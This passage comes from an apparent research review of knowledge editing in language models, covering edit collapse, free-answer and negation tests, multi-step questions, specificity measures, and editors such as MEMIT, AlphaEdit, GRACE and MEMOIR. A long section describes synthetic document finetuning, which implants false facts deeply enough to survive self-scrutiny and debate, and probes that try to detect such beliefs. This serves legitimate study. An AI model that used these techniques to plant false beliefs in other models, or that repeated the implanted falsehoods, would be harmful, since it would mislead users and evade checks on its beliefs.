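In the experiments, methods that ignored past edits broke down within a few hundred edits, while MEMIT with a history penalty lasted until about 6,000, when its weight norm shot up. The theory explains the slow drift better than this collapse. Its logarithmic limit does not predict the jump because it assumes that the keys and the required changes stay below a fixed size. But both depend on the edited model, so damage from earlier edits can make later updates larger, which causes further damage.

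With the batch-equivalent version of MEMIT, Qwen3-8B gave the new answer for 98.8% of edits after 1,000 CounterFact edits and 91.3% after 10,000. Its MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%, and specificity, again measured strictly, from 11.3% to 8.8%. The norm of the most affected layer still grew by 25%, from 170 to 212, though more slowly towards the end. The method has to keep a copy of the original weights to compute keys and required changes from the undamaged model. It is exactly equivalent to a batch only for a single layer, or for several layers edited independently.

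Making updates sparse helped much less. RECT, an earlier method, zeroes all but the largest entries of each update. When Liu and colleagues added it to a version of AlphaEdit that ignored past edits, it delayed collapse by at most a few hundred edits. Changing fewer weights per edit is evidently not enough to prevent collapse if the changes still accumulate.

### Retrieval and fine-tuning as alternatives

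An editing method that still works after 10,000 edits may be worse than not editing. *WikiBigEdit* (2025) compared several editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, with two simpler ways to keep a model up to date on a large stream of factual changes. Retrieval looks up relevant facts in an external store and adds them to the prompt, without changing the weights. Continual fine-tuning trains small added matrices (LoRA adapters) on each new set of facts and merges the adapters.

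Retrieval did far better than any of the editing methods, but each answer takes more computation because the system has to search the store and process a longer prompt. Among methods that don't add this computation, continual fine-tuning consistently beat editing at scale. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit or its successors, so the results may not apply to them.

This result seems to contradict the poor scores for fine-tuning in the editing papers, but the training methods differed. In the *BetaEdit* tests, fine-tuning with LoRA reached only 48.0% efficacy on Llama-3-8B after 300 CounterFact edits and 0% after 5,000. That model learned one fact at a time, whereas *WikiBigEdit* trained each adapter on a whole set of updates for ten passes. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* similarly attributes fine-tuning's better results than ROME and MEND on 10,000 zsRE facts to optimising all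 the facts together. Part of the apparent advantage of specialised editors may therefore come from tests that feed in facts one by one. Developers could often avoid doing this by waiting and updating the model in batches.

### Edits and later fine-tuning

Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after editing it. If fine-tuning adds a change $D$ to the edited matrix, the output for an edited key $k_*$ shifts by $Dk_*$. A history-aware editor uses its record of earlier keys to keep this shift small, but ordinary fine-tuning has no penalty on the shift. Fine-tuning also changes other layers, which can alter the key itself or how later layers use the value.

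The athlete experiment in *Mechanistic Unlearning* gives some idea of the risk. Retraining brought back many of the old answers, especially after edits guided by causal tracing. But the retraining taught the models closely related facts, so fine-tuning on unrelated text would probably restore fewer old answers.

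## Edited models tested with free answers, negation and implied facts

Someone who uses an edited model asks a question and reads whatever the model writes. Most editing papers test something easier, such as whether the new answer has become more probable than the old one. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, let edited models answer freely. Across six methods, only about 39% of single edits worked, compared with about 96% under the usual test. (This is Wanli Yang, not the Yang of *FisherEdit*.)

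### How the usual test helps the model

Many editing papers test models with teacher forcing. The model predicts one token at a time, and after each prediction the test adds the correct token to the text, whatever the model chose. For example, the question might be "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?", with the answer "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name treated as one token. If the edited model first predicts "Albert", the test counts one error and replaces it with "Wilhelm". The model may well then predict "Conrad" and "Röntgen", since these names usually appear together, and score two out of three. Without the correction, it might have written "Albert Einstein".

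The test also stops generation once the output has as many tokens as the correct answer. An edited Llama-3-8B answered this question with Röntgen's full name and then kept repeating it, which a three-token limit would have cut off. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, it gave the intended "April 1st" but then continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd".

Yang and colleagues built QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions with true answers from three question-answering datasets. Each edit targeted one question the model had got wrong and started from the original model. In the free-answer test, the edited model received a short instruction followed by the question and wrote until it reached a normal stopping point. Another language model then judged the answer. The table gives efficacy for Llama-2-7b-chat. FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and GRACE and WISE add separate modules to hold the corrections.

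| Method | QAEdit, usual test | QAEdit, free answer | CounterFact, usual test | CounterFact, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100.0% | 61.1% | 100.0% | 86.7% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 99.7% | 47.8% |
| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 99.6% | 83.6% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 99.7% | 79.7% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 99.9% | 52.1% |

On paraphrased QAEdit questions, ROME fell from 74.4% to 41.1%.

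The two tests differ in four ways. Yang and colleagues examined each difference separately on Llama-3-8B with 3,000 QAEdit questions, and their results show how much each one lowers the edited model's score.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0% | 98.5% | 96.5% | 90.8% |
| Instruction added before the question | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% | 83.8% |
| No correct tokens supplied | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% | 59.2% |
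| Another model judges the answer | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% | 48.2% |
| No fixed length | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% | 10.8% |

Removing the fixed length has the largest effect for all four methods and accounts for more than half of ROME's loss. Much of the gap therefore comes from models that give the right answer and then fail to stop. This is unsurprising for ROME, because its search for the new value optimizes only for the answer, not for what follows it. Failing to stop is a real fault, but it is different from failing to learn the fact, so ROME's 78.3% is probably a fairer estimate of how often the edit itself worked.

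Editing was much less successful when edits were made one after another. After 1,000 QAEdit edits, Llama-3-8B answered 0.1% of the edited questions correctly with ROME and none with MEMIT. FT-M did best, with 53.1% correct on Llama-2-7b-chat, but its specificity on that model was only 7.2%. GRACE left unrelated answers intact, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded. The paper reports an average of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but its table shows that this figure includes FT-M. Without FT-M, the average is about 3%.

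MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits at once, though it still scored below 30%. FT-M did best with one edit at a time, so the benefit of batching that *WikiBigEdit* suggests may depend on the fine-tuning method. Yang and colleagues did not test AlphaEdit or the later methods that keep a record of earlier edits.

### Asking what a fact is not

If an edit has taught the model that Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is English, the model should not complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English". In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Wei Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested nine locate-then-edit methods on such prompts, using two models and four datasets, with 2,000 edits made in batches of 100. They also reversed the experiment by editing in the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is *not* English.

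The table shows how often Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave exactly the new answer ("English") after AlphaEdit edits. The second and fourth columns of figures should be low.

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is" | Edit "is", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is not" | Edit "is not", ask "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterFact | 95.6% | 73.1% | 96.0% | 83.0% |
| zsRE | 94.2% | 87.5% | 93.6% | 86.8% |
| MQuAKE | 91.4% | 53.4% | 89.8% | 73.2% |
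| Wiki-Counterfact | 65.4% | 4.2% | 64.2% | 36.2% |

The other eight methods did about as badly. On CounterFact, they gave the new answer to between 67% and 77% of the negated prompts.

Liu and colleagues suspect that the editors exploit shortcuts. They argue that an editor that searches for the smallest change that produces "English" may simply tie "Darrieux" to "English", regardless of the words in between. They compare this to an adversarial attack, which can make an image classifier label a panda as a gibbon by adding noise that means nothing to a person.

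The way these methods work offers a less dramatic explanation. They store the new value at the last token of the subject, so the edited layer returns the same value whether "is" or "is not" follows, and later layers have to account for the "not". Meng and colleagues argue that the model retrieves facts from its original training at the same point. If so, the unedited model might be just as likely to complete the negated prompt with "French" as the edited model is to complete it with the new value.

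Liu and colleagues do not report how often the unedited model, given a negated prompt about a fact it has learned, completes it with the answer the negation rules out. Their test therefore cannot show whether models handle negation worse for edited facts than for ordinary ones. The nearest evidence comes from a different task, judging statements rather than completing sentences. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often wrongly judge negated text to contain false claims, and that using AlphaEdit to add negated facts reduced these errors only slightly.

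The reversed edits are stronger evidence against the editing methods. Before editing, Llama-3-8B ranks the new answer above the old one for only about 8% of CounterFact facts. After an edit that negates the new answer, it gives that answer to the plain question 83% of the time, so the edit must be the cause.

On Wiki-Counterfact, however, Llama-3 gave the new answer to only 4% to 8% of negated prompts after editing with each of the nine methods, so the claim that all nine "collapse entirely" on all four datasets is too strong. The paper says error rates are usually higher on this dataset than on the others, but its table contradicts this. The low rates don't show that the model understood the negation, because the measure counts only exact matches and the model may have continued with some other word. After AlphaEdit edits, it still rated the new answer above the old one for 78.2% of these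 prompts.

By late 2026, there seems to be no published reply to this paper and no editing method reported to pass its negation test.

### Judging the edited statement

Liu and colleagues also prompted the edited models to label statements such as "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is English" true or false. They excluded statements that the model labeled true both before and after the edit, and statements that it did not label either true or false before the edit. Each pair of figures gives efficacy, followed by the share of the remaining statements that the edited model labeled true.

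| Model and method | CounterFact | zsRE | MQuAKE | Wiki-Counterfact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, MEMIT | 98.2% / 64.6% | 95.4% / 64.4% | 96.7% / 32.8% | 77.5% / 60.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, AlphaEdit | 95.6% / 76.5% | 94.2% / 70.9% | 91.4% / 33.5% | 65.4% / 65.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MEMIT | 93.4% / 37.3% | 96.5% / 48.8% | 69.9% / 14.9% | 58.0% / 13.6% |

This test uses no negation, yet the edited model still often rejects a statement that it would produce itself. The one exception in the table is AlphaEdit on Wiki-Counterfact with Llama-3, where the two scores are almost equal.

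The test has a gap of its own, because the correct answer is always "true". It never asks about a claim that should still be false, such as that Darrieux's mother tongue is Spanish. A damaged model that calls everything true would therefore score 100%. Something like this may explain the result for one method, EMMET, on MQuAKE with Qwen2.5, where the model gave the new answer 38.2% of the time but called 74.1% of the statements true. (How well an edited fact survives when someone argues against it is a separate question.)

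### Facts that follow from an edit

An edit should also change the answers that depend on it. If an edit makes a person a citizen of Japan, the model should give Tokyo as the capital of that person's country. Two benchmarks made this a standard test. MQuAKE (2023) uses questions that chain several facts, and RippleEdits (2024) tests the wider consequences of an edit. According to *HyperPatch* (2026), the current version of MQuAKE has 3,000 invented cases, divided evenly between chains of two, three and four facts. A companion set has 1,868 changes that really happened.

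Overall scores on these questions can mislead because they combine two kinds of question, one easier than the other. In "What country is the author of this book a citizen of?", the edited fact is the last step, and the answer, "Japan", is the word the edit taught the model to produce. In "What is the capital of the author's country?", the edited fact is the first step, and the answer never appears in the edit. In *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, Shi (2026) found that 241 of 300 two-step MQuAKE questions were of the first, easier kind, and fine-tuned models answered 81% to 89% of those correctly. The table gives accuracy on 213 questions of the harder kind, which the models had to answer without writing out their reasoning.

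| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model, original facts | 54% | 51% | 52% |
| Fine-tuning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| CaKE | 27% | 34% | 31% |
| LEGIBLE | 71% | 62% | 63% |

CaKE trains the model on extra practice questions that another language model writes for each edit, but these questions made little difference here. Shi argues that the model can still reason from one fact to the next, but that fine-tuning stores the new fact in the wrong form. To find the capital, the model must first represent "the author's country" as Japan in its middle layers. Fine-tuning teaches it to output the word "Japan" at the end but leaves those layers representing the old country. The fine-tuned and CaKE models answered with the edited word itself in 25% to 56% of their errors, such as "Japan" when asked for a head of state.

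Shi tested this explanation by changing only the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the country. He replaced it with the vector that the original model produces for "Japan" in "This is about Japan". On fill-in versions of the questions, this raised the edited Qwen2.5 models' scores from 21–28% to about 55%. Inserting the vector for the old country or an unrelated one gave scores of at most 20%.

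LEGIBLE, Shi's own method, builds this replacement into training. If $h$ is the edited model's vector at the end of "the country of citizenship of" the person, and $e$ is the original model's vector for "Japan" at the same layer, it adds the penalty

$$\frac{\lVert h - e \rVert^2}{\lVert e \rVert^2}$$

to the usual prediction loss. A second penalty keeps the vectors for three other people's countries where they were. In Qwen2.5, the first quantity was 0.70 before the edit, 0.79 after fine-tuning and 0.16 after LEGIBLE.

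This is the best recent result for two-step questions answered without written reasoning, but the test conditions were favourable. Each case had its own small set of added weights, so edits could not accumulate, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the right name anywhere. The edits also damaged much of what the models knew about neighbouring facts. Qwen2.5 kept only 66% of its correct answers about other subjects with the same relation, and Llama-3 kept 46%, compared with 42% and 26% after plain fine-tuning.

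Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, edited a different kind of model, which looks up a stored vector for each short sequence of tokens. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has such a memory. An edit to one of these vectors can affect the model's computation only when the text contains that sequence, so it comes closer than any feed-forward edit to a change that unrelated inputs cannot reach. The difficulty is that facts share sequences, and a paraphrase may use different ones. EngramEdit therefore generates several phrasings of each fact and solves for all the changes together, minimising

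$$\lVert AU - B \rVert^2 + \sum_j \lambda_j \lVert u_j \rVert^2$$

where row $j$ of $U$ is the change $u_j$ to one stored vector, $A$ records which phrasing uses which vectors, and $B$ holds the changes that the phrasings need. The penalty $\lambda_j$ is larger for short or common sequences.

Suppose a prompt uses two vectors, one for "Danielle Darrieux" with a penalty of 1 and one for "of Danielle Darrieux" with a penalty of 0.1. If the model adds the two vectors, the edit makes about 83% of the required change in the longer phrase's vector and 8% in the shorter one's, leaving 8% undone. Most of the edit then affects only texts that contain the longer phrase.

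On CounterFact, Cai and colleagues report 99.5% efficacy and 97.0% generalisation, and specificity fell only from 86.8% to 85.2%. On MQuAKE, when the model wrote out its reasoning, accuracy was nearly three times that of the next-best method. That gain isn't comparable with Shi's results, because once a model has written "she is a citizen of Japan", it can read the country from its own text, which avoids the problem LEGIBLE addresses.

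Some multi-step results still come from the easier kind of scoring. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that its method beat the strongest alternative by 6.3% on chains of two facts and 15.8% on chains of four. In these tests, an answer counts as correct if the model scores it higher than the old one, even if the model would not generate it.

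Asking the same question in another language is a simpler test of whether an edit carries over. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* reports results for Llama-3.1-8B after it was edited in English with AlphaEdit. The model preferred the new answer for 97.0% of CounterFact facts in English and 89.6% in German, but only 58.7% in Hindi and 57.9% in Chinese.

### Measuring what an edit left alone

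Specificity scores can also miss damage to a model. In *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Anand (2026) made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. Three fell to chance on MMLU, although edit success stayed at 100% and the usual specificity test detected no problem. Some edited models also became worse at deciding which retrieved documents to rely on for facts that had not been edited. In the quarter of cases where the model was most confident, its error rate rose from 21.7% to 34.2%.

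In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (January 2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues, the group behind the negation test, object that the usual specificity tests compare the edited model with a fixed correct answer instead of with the unedited model. On zsRE's unrelated questions, the unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct agreed with the dataset's answer only 33% of the time. Even then, its wording matched exactly in just 0.5% of cases, since a model may write "MIT" where the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology".

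Teacher forcing makes this problem hard to see because it gives the model the correct earlier tokens of the answer. After "Massachusetts", for example, a model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. On questions where the model disagreed with the dataset, it still predicted 37.6% of the answer's tokens correctly, close to the 40.6% on questions where it agreed.

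CounterFact's comparison of two answers has the opposite weakness, because it detects a change only if the new answer becomes more probable than the old one. If an edit made the model name a third university as someone's workplace, the test could still count the original fact as intact.

Their proposed measure needs no correct answer. It takes the $k$ most probable next tokens after an unrelated question, before and after the edit, and computes the share that the two sets have in common:

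$$\frac{|S_k^{\text{before}} \cap S_k^{\text{after}}|}{k}$$

If four of the original top five tokens are still in the top five after editing, the score is 80%. With $k = 1$, the score shows how often the model's first choice stayed the same. It is used alongside KL divergence, which compares the full probability distributions. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 2,000 edits in one batch.

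| Method | CounterFact, usual specificity | CounterFact, same first choice | zsRE, usual specificity | zsRE, same first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 89.3% | 100% | 38.6% | 100% |
| MEMIT | 87.7% | 76.8% | 43.3% | 46.0% |
| AlphaEdit | 87.2% | 71.2% | 45.3% | 32.6% |
| PMET | 83.9% | 61.2% | 47.8% | 13.1% |

On zsRE, the usual score and the new one rank these methods in opposite orders, and all of them score higher than the unedited model on the usual one. The new score is also more sensitive to the setting that controls how strongly MEMIT protects old associations. When Liu and colleagues varied this setting by a factor of 10,000, the usual CounterFact score ranged only from 87.1% to 89.7%, while the share of unchanged first choices ranged from 74.1% to 95.4%.

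Some of that agreement is expected, because the setting penalises changes to the layer's outputs and the new measure counts changes to the model's predictions. The first token can also change without the model losing the fact. On zsRE, exact matches with the dataset's answers rose from 0.2% to about 5% after MEMIT edits, which suggests that the edited model had picked up the dataset's short style of answer. That style may account for some of the changed first tokens. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (Wan, Lao and colleagues, 2025) also compares answers before and after the edit, but under both teacher forcing and free generation. Comparing freely generated answers covers more than the first token, but it can still count a harmless change of wording as damage.

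## How deeply edited models believe a new fact

An edited model may give the new answer and then drop it as soon as someone objects. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested for this by measuring belief depth, which is how closely an implanted fact behaves like one the model learned in ordinary training. A deeply believed fact should affect related tasks, survive a challenge, and produce activations like those for true statements.

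Researchers compared three ways of implanting false facts in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The first was prompting. Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 persuasive system prompts for each fact, and the researchers used the best one. The second was AlphaEdit. The third, synthetic document finetuning (SDF), trains the model on thousands of generated documents that treat the fact as true.

The 24 facts fall into four grades of plausibility.

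| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious: contradicts basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |
| Subtle: sounds plausible but is wrong | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Before the knowledge cutoff: contradicts past news | 5 | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down LIV Golf in 2022 |
| After the knowledge cutoff: contradicts nothing in the training data | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

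The last grade, egregious facts, is the least informative about the methods because the unedited model often already favoured the false version. One example is the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C) instead of 350°F (177°C).

### Forty thousand documents about cake

Each fact starts as a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true. In the cake world, for example, bakers also use frozen butter and a quarter of a cup of vanilla extract. A language model lists types of document that might mention the fact, such as textbooks and news articles, and proposes specific documents of each type. It then writes and revises each one. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each and costs roughly $16 to $80 per fact.

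A model trained only on these documents tends to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations. To reduce this, Slocum and colleagues added 40,000 ordinary web pages to the training data and began each synthetic document with a fixed marker, which the model saw but was not trained to predict. The model could then learn to write about the fact after the marker without learning to mention it elsewhere.

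The variety of the documents mattered more than their realism. Training on paraphrases of the universe context worked about as well as training on the varied documents for direct questions, but much less well for tasks that involved the fact only indirectly.

### The cake fact under test

Slocum and colleagues used three kinds of task to test whether a model applies the fact when not asked about it directly. Downstream tasks included writing code for a smart oven. To test causal implications, they asked about temperature-related safety rules in commercial bakeries. To test rough estimates, they asked for a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long ovens last at their usual temperature. Claude 4 Sonnet judged whether each answer fitted the true or the false fact, and the scores exclude answers too vague to classify.

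The paper's scores, mostly presented as charts, show that prompting and SDF both made the model use the new facts in these tasks, though less reliably for egregious ones. AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, often implanting one part of a story without the rest.

Prompting and SDF differed more when the model had to defend the fact. In the self-scrutiny test, a system prompt began "You were just finetuned on something false" and told the model to answer from common sense and first principles. Prompted models often went back to giving the true answer, while SDF models' answers changed little. For example, one false fact was that Kansas voters had passed an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022. The prompted model and the AlphaEdit model both correctly said that voters had defeated it, but the SDF model repeated the invented result of 52% to 48%.

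SDF models also held up better in a four-turn debate with another language model, often arguing back with details from the invented story. To check whether the SDF models were only role-playing, Slocum and colleagues told an unedited model to pretend that the facts were true. It did well on direct questions but abandoned the facts under self-scrutiny. When a false answer could cause real harm, it gave up subtle and pre-cutoff facts much more readily than the SDF models did.

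### Where finetuning fails

SDF was weakest on claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe in the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find the error in a text. When models read both the true and the false account and had to choose the more likely one, neither prompting nor SDF worked well for such claims.

These facts also needed more varied training data. One was that programmers commonly use an "ignore below" comment to mark code that reviewers then skip. The model's answers to open questions fitted this claim 80% of the time after training on 40,000 different documents, but only 50% of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000 documents. The unedited model's probability of picking the false answer in a two-option question explained about 60% of the variation in SDF's success on most tests.

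Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B and used several methods to make it reason for longer, up to 1,200 tokens, but none consistently weakened the beliefs. Once, the model wrote that 350°F was the common advice for cakes but still gave 450°F as its answer. Models changed position during their reasoning in at most 10% of cases.

This is weak evidence about models that reason at much greater length. The researchers stopped at 1,200 tokens, far fewer than Qwen3.5-27B generated in the AIME test of sparse attention, because the model had begun to repeat itself. Current training also may not teach models to question facts they have learned.

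Outside evidence had a larger effect. A search result containing the true account greatly weakened SDF beliefs, but one containing the false account swayed the unedited model about as much. The test may therefore mainly measure how far models defer to search results.

### What the activations add

Slocum and colleagues trained probes on Llama's activations for 200 true and false statements, then applied them to the implanted facts. If a model believes the implanted cake fact, a probe should label the statement about 450°F true and the one about 350°F false. Models given facts through either prompting or SDF usually passed this test, except on egregious facts. But prompted models often abandoned the same facts under pressure, so passing does not show that a belief is deep.

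A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B with 20 false and 20 true facts, all implanted with synthetic documents, and 20 facts that the researchers did not implant. They trained probes on 59 of the 60 topics and tested them on the remaining one. Because some of the implanted facts were true, a probe could not succeed just by recognising which facts had been implanted. The probes still identified most of the false facts, but missed all the post-cutoff ones and three of the five pre-cutoff ones.

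A probe can identify a false fact without detecting disbelief. One of the probes partly relied on features related to how normal or unusual something is, and the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) objects more broadly that checking whether SDF has worked requires the same methods as checking whether any other model holds a belief, and that role-play remains a possible explanation in both cases.

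### Was the comparison fair to AlphaEdit?

AlphaEdit replaces one short answer with another, such as "French" with "English". To use it on a whole story, Slocum and colleagues split each universe context into single-sentence claims and rewrote each claim as a subject, an old object and a new object. A short version such as "The amendment passed by 52%-48%" does not identify the amendment, but a longer version mixes the rest of the sentence into the activations that AlphaEdit uses as the key. Trying several rewrites of each claim did not help consistently.

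The claims about the new oven temperature, frozen butter and vanilla extract all concern cake baking, so they probably also interfered with one another, as edits that share a subject do in BetaEdit. According to the appendix, the edits changed the up-projection matrix, whereas MEMIT and AlphaEdit change the output matrix. Unless this is an error in the description, the experiment did not test the standard method.

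SDF, by contrast, used about 20 million tokens for each fact and trained rank-64 LoRA adapters. The size of the weight change does not fully explain its advantage, because rank-one adapters also worked well after ten passes through the documents, though they did much worse after one. Each rank-one adapter has the same form as a ROME update, so such a change can support a deep belief if the training is long and varied enough.

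The comparison can help someone choose a method for implanting a detailed story. It does not show how deeply a model would believe a single short fact, such as a new mother tongue for Danielle Darrieux, after an ordinary AlphaEdit edit.

### What finetuning costs in specificity

Even with the web pages and the marker, SDF models mentioned the implanted fact somewhat more often than the original model did. One implanted story exaggerated the success of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS. In one of the paper's examples, the model mentioned the drug when asked about careers in healthcare policy. Asking a model whether it had any surprising beliefs often revealed the implanted fact.

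These tests count unwanted mentions, which are only one kind of side effect. They do not measure whether training a model on the cake fact also changes its advice about bread or biscuits. That would be the equivalent of checking whether an edit about Darrieux changes what the model says about Montesquieu.

SDF can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones, perhaps because the documents present made-up people and institutes as real. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) calls this "reality drift". In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) measured it in Qwen3-8B by asking the model whether names were real or fictional. They subtracted the average probability of "real" for 24 fictional names from the average for 24 real ones. For example, a model that gave real names an average probability of 0.95 and fictional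 ones 0.15 would score 0.80.

Models trained with SDF on a single fact lost much of this ability but scored about the same as the original model on MMLU, GPQA and GSM8K. General ability tests can therefore miss the damage. Sutradhar and Roger used 10,000 documents per fact, so the loss may differ with Slocum and colleagues' method.

### Training a model to believe its prompt

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) needs a new training run for each set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger instead trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, putting a tag that stated the fact before each document. They then put a fact unseen in training into the tag and asked the model questions about it. They counted an answer only if the model acted on the fact without naming the prompt as its source.

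On simple questions, the original model passed 9% of the time. The rate rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. The edited model was less likely than an SDF model to stand by the fact when a user pushed back.

The researchers also decoded the model's intermediate activations into words. Words such as "wrong" and "mistaken" were about as rare for false facts in the tag as for true ones, which suggests that the model did not internally represent the false facts as errors. Further training that rewarded the model for not mentioning the tag raised some belief scores, but Sutradhar and Roger warn that those scores are harder to trust because the training targeted the measure.

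Unlike a weight edit, a fact supplied in this way can be withdrawn by deleting it from the prompt.

### An edit does not say what else should change

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that researchers often cannot say what a correct edit would be. Suppose a model is edited to believe that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots. They could both be American, both Canadian or both from somewhere else, and the edit doesn't determine which.

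The Darrieux edit has the same gap. If her mother tongue was English, she may have been born in England or grown up in France with English-speaking parents. A new answer about her birthplace is a sensible consequence in the first case and damage in the second. A specificity test that requires all her other properties to stay the same implicitly assumes the second case.

The right response also depends on what else the model believes and how reliable the new information is, but an edit request such as "The Space Needle is in London" normally includes no source or evidence. It is also unclear whose beliefs an edit should change, since a model trained on text by many authors may express different beliefs in different contexts.

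Slocum and colleagues' universe contexts partly address this by spelling out some of a new fact's consequences. For example, whoever writes a story about inverse cube gravity can decide whether the year would still have the same length. But the tests then measure how well the model agrees with that writer's version of the world.

Models trained with SDF also do not weigh evidence as a rational reader would. Slocum and colleagues labelled every training document as synthetic and as intended to make models believe something false, but belief fell only for egregious facts. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference either.

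### A test with a known right answer

Hase and colleagues built an artificial dataset for which they could calculate the consequences of an edit. They used Wikidata, a public database of facts, to generate 204 million tokens of simple sentences and trained an 83-million-parameter transformer on them. Some properties in the data made others more likely; for instance, a person's place of education affected their probable occupation.

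A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities according to the evidence, provided the right answers. If $u$ is a possible university and $o$ an occupation, the probability of that occupation for person $s$ is

$$p(o \mid s) = \sum_u p(o \mid u)\,p(u \mid s)$$

Suppose 10% of university A's graduates and 70% of university B's become politicians. If someone has a 95% chance of having graduated from A and a 5% chance of having graduated from B, they have a 13% chance of being a politician. An edit that reverses the odds of A and B should raise that chance to 67%.

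The researchers edited the transformer by training rank-one adapters on the feed-forward output matrices. The table covers edits that should also have changed the most likely answer to a related question about the same subject. The error is the average difference from the Bayesian probability.

| Question | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90% | 100% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
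| Related fact, same subject | 97% | 1% | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Another subject, same relation | 91% | 90% | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Another subject, related fact | 98% | 98% | 0.34 | 0.34 |

By the usual measures, these edits were excellent, since they always produced the new answer and hardly affected other subjects. But the model almost never changed the related fact, presumably keeping its old answer. For example, after one edit changed a woman's university, the model should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician, but it did not.

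Underdetermination can't explain this failure, because the artificial world had a right answer. The model was very small, though, and Hase and colleagues acknowledge that a larger one might do better. They also suggest that the problem could persist because learning to predict text from a fixed collection never requires a model to revise a belief when the world changes, and a few more training steps on one new sentence may not teach it to do so.

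## Confining updates to sparsely used parameters

ROME, AlphaEdit and similar methods change weights that the model also uses for many other inputs. An alternative is to store each edit in its own parameters, which the model uses only for relevant queries. Sparse computation is one way to do this, because it already selects different parameters for different inputs.

### Corrections stored beside the weights

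Some older methods keep every correction outside the original weights. SERAC (2022) stores a list of edits and uses a classifier to identify queries that fall under one of them. A small separate model answers those queries instead of the original. GRACE (2023) stores a key, a radius and a value for each edit. When a query's activation at a chosen layer lies within a key's radius, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the stored value. WISE (2024) trains a second copy of one feed-forward matrix on the edits, and a router chooses between the copy and the original for each query.

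These methods can't harm an unrelated answer if the query goes to the original weights, but it is hard to decide which queries an edit covers. Suppose GRACE stores the Darrieux edit under "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is". The radius should include "Danielle Darrieux spoke the language" and exclude "The mother tongue of Montesquieu is", even though the Montesquieu prompt shares more words with the stored one. The edit misses paraphrases if the radius is too small and changes the model's answers about other people's mother tongues if it is too large.

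*MEMOIR* (Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues, 2025) compared such methods on zsRE by editing Llama-3-8B-Instruct one fact at a time. Each cell gives efficacy, generalisation and specificity. DEFER is a simplified version of SERAC.

| Method | After 1,000 edits | After 7,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| DEFER | 31% / 31% / 100% | not reported |
| GRACE | 100% / 37% / 100% | 100% / 31% / 100% |
| WISE | 66% / 64% / 100% | 59% / 57% / 100% |
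| AlphaEdit | 84% / 77% / 56% | 2% / 2% / 0% |
| MEMOIR | 95% / 91% / 100% | 90% / 86% / 99% |

GRACE never forgets an edit, but it misses about two thirds of the paraphrases. On Mistral-7B it missed 98% of them after 1,000 edits.

### MEMOIR: a set of columns for each edit

MEMOIR, Wang and colleagues' own method, adds a memory matrix $W_m$ next to the output matrix $W_0$ of one feed-forward layer. The new matrix has the same shape and starts with every entry at zero. If $a$ is the vector of hidden activations, the edited layer returns

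$$W_0\,a + W_m\,\big(M(a) \odot a\big)$$

where the mask $M(a)$ keeps some entries of $a$ and sets the rest to zero. In Llama-3-8B it keeps 4,096 of 14,336. An edit trains only the columns of $W_m$ that correspond to those entries, and $W_0$ never changes.

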